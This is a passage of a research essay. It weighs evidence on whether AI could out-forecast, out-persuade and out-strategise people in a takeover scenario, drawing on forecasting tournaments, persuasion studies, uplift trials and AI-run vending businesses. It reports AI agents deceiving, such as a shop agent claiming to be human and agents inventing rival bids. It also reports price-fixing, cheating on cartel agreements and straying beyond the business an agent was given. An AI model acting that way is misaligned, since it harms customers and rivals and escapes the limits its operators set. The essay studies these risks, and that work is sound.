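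### Why the lead might shrink with distance

Barak and Edelman argue more fully for this kind of limit in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022). Predicting further ahead takes more skill and data, but chance also affects the outcome more. Beyond some horizon, they argue, chance dominates, and the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than someone using a simple rule. For example, a supercomputer easily beats a rule of thumb at predicting tomorrow's weather, but neither can do much better than the seasonal average for a day two months from now.

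Barak and Edelman expect economies and politics to behave similarly, because they contain many people who are each hard to predict. A mind that can process far more information than ours would then have its greatest advantage over fairly short periods, and would lose most of it over the years a plan to take over the world would need. They conclude that people with good short-term AI tools could compete with an AI that made long-term plans.

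Barak and Edelman also offer some evidence about human leaders from Swedish army entrance tests. Men who went on to run companies with 250 or more employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Doctors had scored 1.2 standard deviations above average, although the chief executives earned three times as much as they did. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information were the key to long-range decisions, the people who make those decisions would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above average.

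This evidence is weak. Suppose a company wants a chief executive who is clever, energetic, trusted and knowledgeable about its industry. Very few people are in the top 0.1% for even one of these qualities, so the company will usually settle for someone who is fairly strong in all of them. That person's test score will be modest even if more intelligence would always help. We can also learn little from differences among Swedish conscripts about a mind far outside the human range.

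Readers of the essay made the more basic objection that some trends don't average out over time. Weather returns to its seasonal average, but technology and wealth accumulate, so a small early advantage can grow. Barak replied that a simple rule will capture most of any steady trend, leaving only noise for a cleverer forecaster to work on. That may be right for a forecaster who only watches, but a strategist can also act, and if it can adjust its plan along the way, it doesn't need to foresee every step. Nobody can predict where a drifting boat will be in a week, but a sailor who checks the wind every hour can still reach a chosen port. An AI might also avoid long plans altogether and take a series of short steps that it excels at, such as breaking into computers.

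So the horizon argument, if correct, counts against elaborate schemes that depend on events years away, but much less against an agent that keeps its options open and reacts faster than its opponents.

### Plotting the lead against the horizon

Testers can check the forecasting part of the argument by having AI systems and human experts forecast the same questions, some decided after a week and others after a month, a year or several years. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25, so a forecaster who scores 0.10 on the same questions has removed 60% of that error.

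Suppose the share of the error that people can remove halves with every three months of horizon, while the AI sees twice as far, so that its share halves every six months:

| Months ahead | Error removed by people | Error removed by the AI | AI's lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 89% | 10 |
| 3 | 50% | 71% | 21 |
| 6 | 25% | 50% | 25 |
| 12 | 6% | 25% | 19 |
| 24 | 0.4% | 6% | 6 |

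The AI is better at every horizon, but its lead rises and then falls. If *x* is the share of the error that the AI removes, people remove *x*², so the lead is *x* − *x*², which is largest when *x* is one half. Believers should also expect the lead to shrink at very long horizons, so that result would not prove the sceptic right. The two sides differ over when the lead peaks. A sceptic of the Barak and Edelman kind expects the peak within weeks or months, while an AI planning a long campaign would benefit most from a peak several years ahead.

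Skill can help people forecast further ahead. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study of "superforecasters", the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues. Superforecasters could tell what would happen from what wouldn't 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. World events are evidently predictable enough for skill to improve forecasts more than a couple of months ahead.

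Nobody seems to have published this curve for AI against human experts. One possible source is Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), which lists political forecasts by experts, by users of the forecasting website Metaculus and by three AI systems side by side, and lets readers sort them by horizon. Long-range forecasts take years to check. When Alexander asked two AI forecasters whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040, one said 7% and the other 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%. These forecasts are close to each other, but nobody will know for 14 years whether they are accurate.

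Testers could save time by giving an AI only the information available in, say, early 2024, asking it about events in 2026, and comparing its answers with forecasts that people recorded in 2024. The AI's training data must also stop in 2024, or that data may include the answers, so this method can test only older and weaker models.

### Where AI forecasters stood in late 2026

Metaculus regularly compares a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the best "bots", which are programs that usually research and answer each question with a language model. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals, where zero would mean that they did equally well:

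| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The ten professionals were still ahead in the summer of 2026, but their lead was far from statistically significant (*p* = 0.935). They look stronger when ranked individually, as four of them beat every bot and they took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI would overtake its professionals by the middle of 2027.

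Despite the statistical tie, the bots could really be anywhere from about six points behind to six points ahead, because the reported *p*-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points. If they gained a real lead of three points, testers would need about five seasons of this size to show it convincingly. Testing Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction would take even longer, because it requires using only geopolitical questions, and each season has fewer of those.

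The Metaculus Cup is an open tournament for people and bots. In the spring of 2026, people took the top two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third. In July, Metaculus users gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. A bot won it on 5 September, the first time an AI had won a seasonal Cup, and other bots came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

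The result is weaker evidence than the professionals' narrow lead. A Cup has only about 50 questions and hundreds of entrants, so whoever comes first has probably been lucky as well as good. Preseen's bot had fallen to 40th place midway through the summer Cup, and only two of the ten best people from the spring were in the top ten again. Hindustan Times also points out that the human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best and that the questions look only about four months ahead. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks human judgement still has an edge when forecasting years ahead, though he accepts that competent AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this properly.

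ForecastBench is a separate benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, concluded in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) that the two were now about level. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this. The company sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in the result, but one of its objections deserves attention. It says an AI that relies on prices from prediction markets, where people bet on events, has to follow the market even when the market overreacts to news. If an AI mostly copies the market, its score will show how well the crowd forecasts. Such forecasts would be useful to a customer, but they give a strategist no advantage over opponents who can read the same prices. Testers should therefore include questions that have no market, or score each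 AI by how much it improves on the market price.

Good Judgment adds that in its own work for clients, a small sample, language models have not equalled its forecasters. It also cites Metaculus's statement that professionals had always led the bots by a large margin, which was true in 2025 but doesn't describe the 2026 scores. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, Robert de Neufville (2026) withdrew a similar judgement he had made a year earlier, that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now works with Preseen and thinks the models are close.

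Some AI forecasters have made a lot of money. One of Preseen's developers used a bot to turn $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. But many people have tried this, and newspapers report only the successes. Alexander also suggests that bots could make such profits without being better than the best people at any one question, because they can examine hundreds of markets a week and bet on the few that are mispriced. The developer told him that he couldn't repeat the feat, since his bot had already taken most of the easy money and others had begun to compete for the rest.

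Speed and price may matter more to a strategist than a few points of accuracy. An AI answered Alexander's question about colds in five minutes for $8. A forecast from human superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000. An agent only as good as the experts could still make thousands of forecasts before its opponents had commissioned one.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held so far, but it wasn't really tested until 2026. Before then, AI was plainly worse than the experts, and nobody on either side expected otherwise. AI reaching the human level isn't evidence for either side, because it has to reach that level whether it stops there or goes on to surpass it.

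### Is there room above the best people?

If an event really has a probability *p*, a forecaster who knows and reports *p* will still have an average Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*). That is 0.25 for a fair coin and 0.09 for an event with a 90% chance, and no one can do better without more information. According to Alexander, Metaculus professionals score 0.13 better than someone who always says 50%, which puts them at 0.12. They could not improve on this if every question had one answer with an 86% chance of being right, but they would have plenty of room to improve if most of the questions were nearly certain to someone who understood them well enough. We can't tell from the scores alone which is closer to the truth.

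Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of prediction markets, thinks people may already be near the limit of forecasting accuracy. In that study, markets predicted sports results only 3% better than simple statistical models, and film revenues only 6% better. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), Alexander replied that sport is a poor guide because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched. On Metaculus, the professionals' improvement over always saying 50% is about three times what the markets achieved in sport. Alexander puts the chance that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters at about 70%.

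To see what that might mean, he used a scale on which GPT-4 scores 0, the best AI forecasters 30, professional superforecasters 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. He then estimated AI's maximum score in three ways, each based on a known gap. The third column of the table gives the average probability that an AI with that score would assign to an event that was going to happen, when the market probability was 50%.

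| AI's gain over the best people is as large as ... | Maximum score | Average probability given to the true outcome | Questions called correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gain from simple models to markets in Reeves's study | 56 | 54% | 64% |
| The gain from professional superforecasters to Samotsvety, an elite forecasting team | 65 | 56% | 67% |
| The gap between top human chess and perfect chess | 85 | 62% | 74% |

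The last column, which is not in Alexander's post, shows that moving from 50% to 54% is a larger gain than it sounds. Suppose the AI is calibrated and equally confident about every question. To give the true outcome 54% on average, it must assign 64% to the side it favours and be right 64% of the time, because 0.64 × 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.36 is about 0.54. It would have to do this on questions that the market prices at 50%.

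How much that edge helps a strategist depends on the plan. If a plan needs five such judgements in a row to be right, someone guessing at random will succeed 3% of the time, and the three hypothetical AIs would succeed about 11%, 14% and 23% of the time. Even the best would usually fail, which fits Barak and Edelman's doubts about elaborate schemes. An AI that could make many attempts, or abandon a plan after the first wrong judgement, would do much better.

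The anchors are very rough. Alexander calls some of the arithmetic "napkin math" and says that he relied on AI for more and more of it. Samotsvety's score of 50 is based on the team's own publicity, and one of his reviewers thought 40 was more realistic. A score of 50 puts the team 15 points above the professionals, and adding another 15 gives the second anchor of 65. With a score of 40, the same method gives only 45. For the chess anchor, Alexander multiplies the gap between Samotsvety and the professionals by three, a figure he gets from the handicaps, counted in pawns, that engines can give grandmasters. Adding the result to Samotsvety's score gives 95 or 55, and it isn't clear how he arrived at 85. The exercise shows what a modest improvement would be worth, but not whether AI will achieve one.

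### AI against debate champions and canvassers

The evidence on persuasion is much stronger. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. Several of the researchers work at AISI, which also funded the study. In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants which they were talking to. They measured each persuader's effect against a control group that chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

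The researchers recruited skilled human persuaders. One group consisted of the best performers from a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another consisted of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy proposals themselves, spent an average of eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. A third group consisted of professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 canvassing conversations.

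| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI shifted opinions by about 13 points, more than any group of people did. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person, depending on the group. In the first two experiments, the highest estimate for any individual human persuader was 9.9 points, four points below the AI's average.

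The AI's score shows that the elite debaters had not reached the natural limit of persuasion by text, even though the researchers estimated that chance could account for all the differences between the debaters' results. Similar results among the debaters were therefore poor evidence of a ceiling, and similar scores among the best human forecasters are equally poor evidence that those forecasters are close to the limit of what anyone can foresee.

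In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. They talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had previously raised over £824,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

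### More facts, faster

The study gives little support to the idea that a superior mind would win by strange methods. The researchers chose the AI's approach and wrote it into its instructions. For the policy debates, they told it to provide a lot of information, which earlier research had found to work best. The AI averaged 294 words per message and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half.

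To test whether this difference explained the AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages about as long as the debaters', at about the same speed. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the human and AI groups in the first two experiments, while the number of *accurate* claims accounted for 75%. Participants were bad at spotting falsehoods, and whether they felt that their partner had made things up had almost no connection with the share of the partner's claims that were wrong.

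Patience doesn't seem to have been the deciding factor. The slowed-down AI kept people talking for 6.4 turns on average, compared with 4.7 for the coached debaters, but only tied with them. The researchers also found no sign that the human persuaders got worse as they tired.

The coaching is a good test of whether foreseeing a method is enough to match it. The debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. They understood what it was doing and copied it, making 54% more checkable claims per conversation than before, but their results improved by only one point, which chance could easily explain. They could have put the AI's strategy at the top of a sealed list and still lost, much as masters who know Leela's plan at rook odds usually lose.

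The rules favoured the AI in one respect. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human side's messages, and people couldn't type while they waited for a reply. Narayanan and Kapoor specifically mention people with simple automated tools in their prediction. A debater with a file of prepared paragraphs might close much of the gap, and one with an AI almost certainly would. Nobody has run that comparison here, though it would be easy to add.

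Hackenburg and colleagues list other people who might do better, including experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians, and friends and doctors whom the listener already trusts. The result could also be different in spoken conversation, since an AI can't usefully talk five times as fast as a person.

The effects mostly wore off. When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on donations after about four and a half months. An AI that needed people's support for years would have to keep talking to them. It could do that cheaply, but whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate is still unknown.

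### Is giving to charity against your interest?

An objection in Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay also applies to the donation experiment, which took place a year later. They were discussing an earlier study in which an AI tried to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity. They objected that the sum was small and that people often give to charity voluntarily, so the result revealed little about whether an AI could talk anyone into doing something dangerous. A £1 bonus is even easier to give up, and people lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy in a survey.

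They have a point. Someone who cares about children may give more after learning what a donation can do, because giving serves their own values. They might thank the AI for the information. Testers need a stronger definition of acting against your own interest that they can apply. They could ask people again a week later, once those people know all the facts, including who was talking to them and why. A choice would count as against someone's interest if they would pay to reverse it.

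A suitable experiment might offer each participant £50 to keep a code word secret during an hour's conversation. If they reveal it, they lose the money and nobody else gains. AI systems and human professionals, such as salespeople and negotiators, would try to get the word out of them without threats, and a control group would chat about something else. The testers could vary the sum from £5 to £500 and plot how often each persuader succeeded. If the AI's lead vanished as the stakes rose, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor. If it persisted at £500, their prediction would be in serious trouble. (Testers could refund the money afterwards, as long as participants didn't expect it.)

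Until someone does this, the persuasion half of the prediction, as they worded it, remains undecided. But the evidence counts against their reasoning. They argued that trained people were already near the limit in persuasion and that speed rarely matters outside games, yet in text conversations the AI beat trained people by a wide margin because it was faster. They could count this difference in speed among the minor human limitations they wanted to leave some slack for. But a real opponent wouldn't agree to type at human speed, so the slack would have to cover the advantage that let the AI win.

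The condition about self-interest also excludes some of the most likely ways for an AI to get help. Barak and Edelman doubt that intelligence helps much in manipulating others, and give the example of persuading a dog to part with a bone. A reader replied that people are much better at this than other dogs, because they can distract the dog or offer it something it wants more. A dog that swaps a bone for steak hasn't acted against its interests. Similarly, an AI with money could hire people to do what it needed, and most of them would have no reason to refuse if each job looked harmless.

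## Measuring what AI adds to open-ended work

Researchers can score a forecast when the event happens and a conversation when it ends. But a long campaign against governments would also need work that takes months and has no obvious score, such as writing software, running laboratories and managing companies. Researchers usually study this kind of work by measuring uplift, which is how much better people do with an AI system than a comparison group does without it.

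### How to build an uplift trial

Suppose a company finds that engineers who use AI finish twice as many projects as those who don't. The AI may have caused the difference, or the most energetic engineers may have been the first to try it. Randomly assigning who gets the AI separates these explanations, because the two groups then otherwise differ only by chance. The comparison group should keep everything else it normally has, including the internet.

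Testers also have to choose the outcome before they see the data. If they measure 20 unrelated things and the AI affects none of them, there is still a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% level. Whoever judges the work shouldn't know which group produced it.

The hardest choice is whether to measure activity or results. Results, such as a product that people use, matter more, but they are rare and take a long time to appear. Even a small trial can detect a change in activity, such as lines of code written or experiments begun, because there is so much of it.

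### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model how a biologist builds a virus from its genetic sequence. A computer assigned 77 participants to use the internet and language models, and 76 to use the internet with AI blocked. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Couriers mixed the two groups' samples so that the assessors couldn't tell which group a sample came from.

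The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

In an unplanned analysis, the researchers then fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that language models multiply the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a drop of about a quarter to more than a doubling, including no effect, but a tripling is unlikely.

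The group with language models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, but this didn't lead to more people finishing. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Subject experts and superforecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. They were much too optimistic about both groups, but the trial's wide interval doesn't rule out the ratio they expected, 2.25.

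The trial used mid-2025 models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 available for about the last two weeks. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

### When nobody wants to be in the comparison group

Most of the other evidence comes from software development. In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, ran a trial in which it asked experienced programmers to list their tasks, then randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. People still quote this figure, but the tools tested are now long out of date.

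Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the trial with newer tools. Programmers from the original study took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR calls the data unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had left tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it.

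The tasks that programmers held back were probably those on which AI helps most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger, estimates a speed-up of 6% over all tasks but 12% on those that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and fixed tasks. It could also assign each programmer to use AI for everything or for nothing, but then even more AI enthusiasts would refuse to take part.

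### Twice the pull requests

When researchers can't find a willing comparison group, they have to compare people who adopted AI with those who hadn't yet. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year. The company counted merged pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that were accepted. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2.

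Not all of that increase came from AI. He and colleagues compared developers with their own past and with coworkers in the same month, and estimated the gain from AI at 1.46 times. Two stricter methods gave smaller estimates, one of them not statistically significant. The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. But nobody measured the value of the extra code.

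Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each one who adopted AI tools with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Their estimates for people who adopted every generation of tools, up to agents that work unsupervised, fall at each stage between writing code and releasing it:

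| What they counted | Multiple after adopting AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gain is 180% if measured in commits but 30% if measured in releases. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces, where the number of new apps had risen but the total use of new apps in their first three months had not.

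### Why the gains shrink

Code is useful only after someone has decided what to build, checked the code and released it. If AI speeds up the writing while people do the rest at their old pace, unfinished work piles up. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25. It measures how easily one can replace the other, with 0 meaning not at all.

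To see what 0.25 implies, let X be the amount of code written and H the human work of checking and releasing it, both equal to 1 before AI arrives. If the two count equally, then

output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

Doubling both inputs doubles the output. Doubling only the code raises output by 21%, and multiplying the code by 17 raises it by 26%, which is the most that any amount of code could add.

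People can loosen this limit by checking less. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%. The share of changes that the company later had to undo did not rise, which is somewhat reassuring. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human reviewers were writing fewer comments per thousand lines, even on code with no trace of AI. A hostile plan hidden in such code might succeed because nobody read it, which would be a real danger but one that any security officer could foresee today.

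The limit also applies to a strategist that needs people to carry out or approve its plans, but not to one that could do every stage itself. Experiments where agents work alone are therefore the most informative.

### Research questions with unpublished answers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two AI papers that nobody outside had yet seen. Each agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented processors to produce a paper of its own. The people who had written the original papers then graded the results. (Kapoor and Narayanan, who predicted that AI would not meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting, both worked on the study.)

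The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed machines, but the graders gave their papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One agent had set aside 42 hours for exploring ideas but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing their approach, and both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went much the same way.

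Both graders recognised the agents' starting hypotheses as similar to their own first ideas, which is the most relevant finding for the claim about unforeseen means. If experts had listed hypotheses beforehand, they would probably have included the agents' hypotheses. But the agents were plainly worse researchers than the graders, so the finding doesn't show whether a better researcher's ideas would look equally familiar.

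Twelve of the study's coauthors had also recorded forecasts before the runs. Ten correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher wouldn't. Nine of the 11 who answered another question wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The median forecast probability of at least a weak acceptance was 30%. In this small sample, the forecasters predicted the agents' poor judgement better than their competence.

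Two papers is a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they read. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the question, but that seems unlikely to explain scores this low.

### Shops run by agents

In two trials of AI vending agents, the surprising strategies came from the customers. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes the start-up Andon Labs' first attempt to put an agent in charge of a real business. In that trial, Project Vend, Claude ran a vending machine at Anthropic's San Francisco office. It lost money at first, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer and let the staff talk it into steep discounts. Another vending agent went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded it to give away all its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

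In 2026 Andon Labs gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 and a shop in San Francisco with two human employees. By April the shop had lost about $13,000, according to *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian-language report on bzh.life based on a Bloomberg article. Luna had ordered too many kinds of scented candle and scheduled too few staff for the weekend. In August it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the lateness policy it had written, according to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. A reporter who visited in September found no customers.

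PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) is much more favourable about a Stockholm café run by another agent, Mona. But neither business can be compared with a closely matched business run by a human. New shops often lose money whoever runs them, and new cafés attract curious customers, so nobody can say how much of either result was due to the AI.

Simulations are easier to repeat. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending business for a year, dealing with dishonest suppliers and customers who want refunds. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Futurism reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 led with just over $8,000. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, roughly eight times as much, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Claude Opus 5 later averaged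 $11,182, a record according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. However, it was competing against other models' machines, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

### Did the agents surprise anyone?

The agents' tactics attracted more attention than their profits. In the run that Opus 5 won, all the models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026). Opus 5 invented rival bids to pressure suppliers. It also tried to become a wholesaler, which was outside the business it had been given, as Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor depend on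 it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

A competition lawyer would recognise all of these, since cartels, members who cheat on them, and bluffs about a cheaper quote are old practices. The instructions also encouraged such behaviour, because they told the models to "do whatever it takes", according to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026). A year earlier, Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), on its real vending machines, had listed broad categories of behaviour its staff were looking for, including power-seeking, deception and scamming customers. Categories that broad shouldn't count as forecasts of particular strategies, but a panel that had read the instructions would surely have listed price-fixing.

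It isn't clear that the dishonest tactics increased earnings. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier models and earned less. But at its highest setting, the model also had to condense its memory more than twice as often as its predecessor, which could explain the lower earnings equally well. How often a bluff works on a simulated supplier also depends on how the supplier was programmed or on the model playing it.

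### Known work, done faster

Nearly all of this evidence concerns work that people already knew how to do. The novices in the laboratory were trying to carry out established procedures, and the developers wrote more features and fixed more bugs than before. A trial in which AI triples the number of bugs fixed per week is good evidence that AI makes people faster. But that result would be about as likely whether or not AI could think of a strategy that nobody foresaw, so its likelihood ratio for that claim is close to 1.

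Someone who believes the claim can reply that enough speed leads to new strategies. If an unusual approach works one time in 100, a team that can try only one will almost certainly fail, while a team that can try 100 different ones has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works. This is a fair point, and it may partly explain AI's successes in mathematics. But trying many approaches helps only if the team loses little when an approach fails and can tell when one has worked, and neither is true of most plans against a government. An uplift figure alone also can't show whether the teams used their extra speed to try new approaches or to repeat the familiar one.

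### Adding novelty to a trial

Testers can find out by recording *how* each participant tried to reach the goal. The goal must leave the method open. Suppose 200 teams each get a month to cut the electricity bill of a similar warehouse by a fifth, and chance decides which 100 of them may use AI. Before the trial, a panel of energy engineers lists the approaches it expects and the testers seal the list. Afterwards, judges who don't know which teams had AI decide whether each team's main approach was on the list. The table shows two ways in which AI could double the number of successes:

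| | Without AI | With AI, outcome A | With AI, outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams using a listed approach | 90 | 90 | 60 |
| ... of which succeeded | 27 | 54 | 30 |
| Teams using an unlisted approach | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| ... of which succeeded | 3 | 6 | 30 |
| All successes | 30 | 60 | 60 |

An ordinary uplift trial would show successes doubling in both outcomes. In outcome A, AI helped teams carry out the approaches they had chosen, and a tenth of the successes used unlisted approaches, the same share as without AI. In outcome B, half of the successes used unlisted approaches, which succeeded more often than listed ones (75% against 50%). The rise from 10 to 40 teams trying unlisted approaches would be about five standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. The gap between 75% and 50% calls for more caution, because teams chose their own approaches and the best teams may have been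 the most willing to try unlisted ones. Testers can compare these rates only if they also record failures, as with AI's attempts at open mathematical problems.

A third group of teams, with no AI but three months instead of one, would help show whether AI adds ideas or only speed. If these teams succeeded as often as the AI teams and by the same unlisted methods, AI would have saved the AI teams time without giving them anything they couldn't have found without it. The testers could also give a second panel the same AI and ask the panel for a list. If that list covered most of the approaches in outcome B, defenders with the AI could have foreseen them.

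Researchers could have done this in existing trials with little extra work. Hong and colleagues gave participants goals without procedures and kept logs of their chats and searches. Kirgis and colleagues came closest. They collected forecasts beforehand and asked graders to score originality, and the graders gave one paper 3 out of 4 and the other 2. But the graders chose these scores after reading the papers, so the scores can't replace a sealed list.

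### The two firms

Barak and Edelman proposed, as a thought experiment, the comparison that would reveal the most about strategy: a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers against a firm made up entirely of AI. They think this is the right contest because people facing a hostile AI would have AI tools of their own. In the first firm, an AI adviser must explain how each decision will improve something people can measure, such as market share. In the second, the AI follows a long-term strategy that may have no short explanation, so its owners must trust it blindly. Barak and Edelman expect the AI chief executive to have little or no advantage, because they think skill matters less over long horizons.

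The paper partly concedes in a footnote that chess is an awkward precedent for its argument. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and an engine consistently beat engines alone. Major tournaments for these teams seem to have stopped once engines became much stronger, presumably because the person no longer added anything.

Nobody appears to have run the experiment with real firms. Testers could run it with small online retailers, three in each of 50 separate markets. In each market, experienced managers who get a share of the profits would lead the first firm, and AI would do the rest of its office work. AI would run the second firm, and people would only pack boxes and sign what the law requires a person to sign. The third firm would be the same as the second, except that its AI would start each month with a fresh plan and aim only at that month's profit. All three would use the same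 model, receive new versions on the same day and start with $100,000. They would also pay the same management charge, so that an AI-run firm couldn't win just by saving a manager's salary.

The main measure should be each firm's value after debts and fines, as estimated by a valuer who doesn't know who runs it. Every quarter, the managers and some outside retailers would also seal forecasts of what the AI-run firms will do next, which would give a coverage rate. Given what happened in Vending-Bench, the testers would need to set a rule about cartels and fraud before they start. The simplest rule would be to give a lawyer in every firm a veto over illegal acts.

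Three years seems the minimum, because some strategies take years to pay off. If the two main kinds of firm were equally good, the AI-run firm would rarely win more than 32 of 50 markets by chance. An AI with a true win rate of 70% would win more than 32 nearly four times in five. The starting money for 150 firms comes to $15 million, which is small compared with what AI companies spend.

| Result | What it would mean |
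|---|---|
| Firms led by people keep level or win | Barak and Edelman are right, at least for this model and this trade |
| Both kinds of AI-run firm win by about the same margin | AI manages better from day to day, and long plans add little |
| AI-run firms with long plans win by the most, and the forecasters listed most of their strategies | AI is better at long-term strategy, but people can see it coming |
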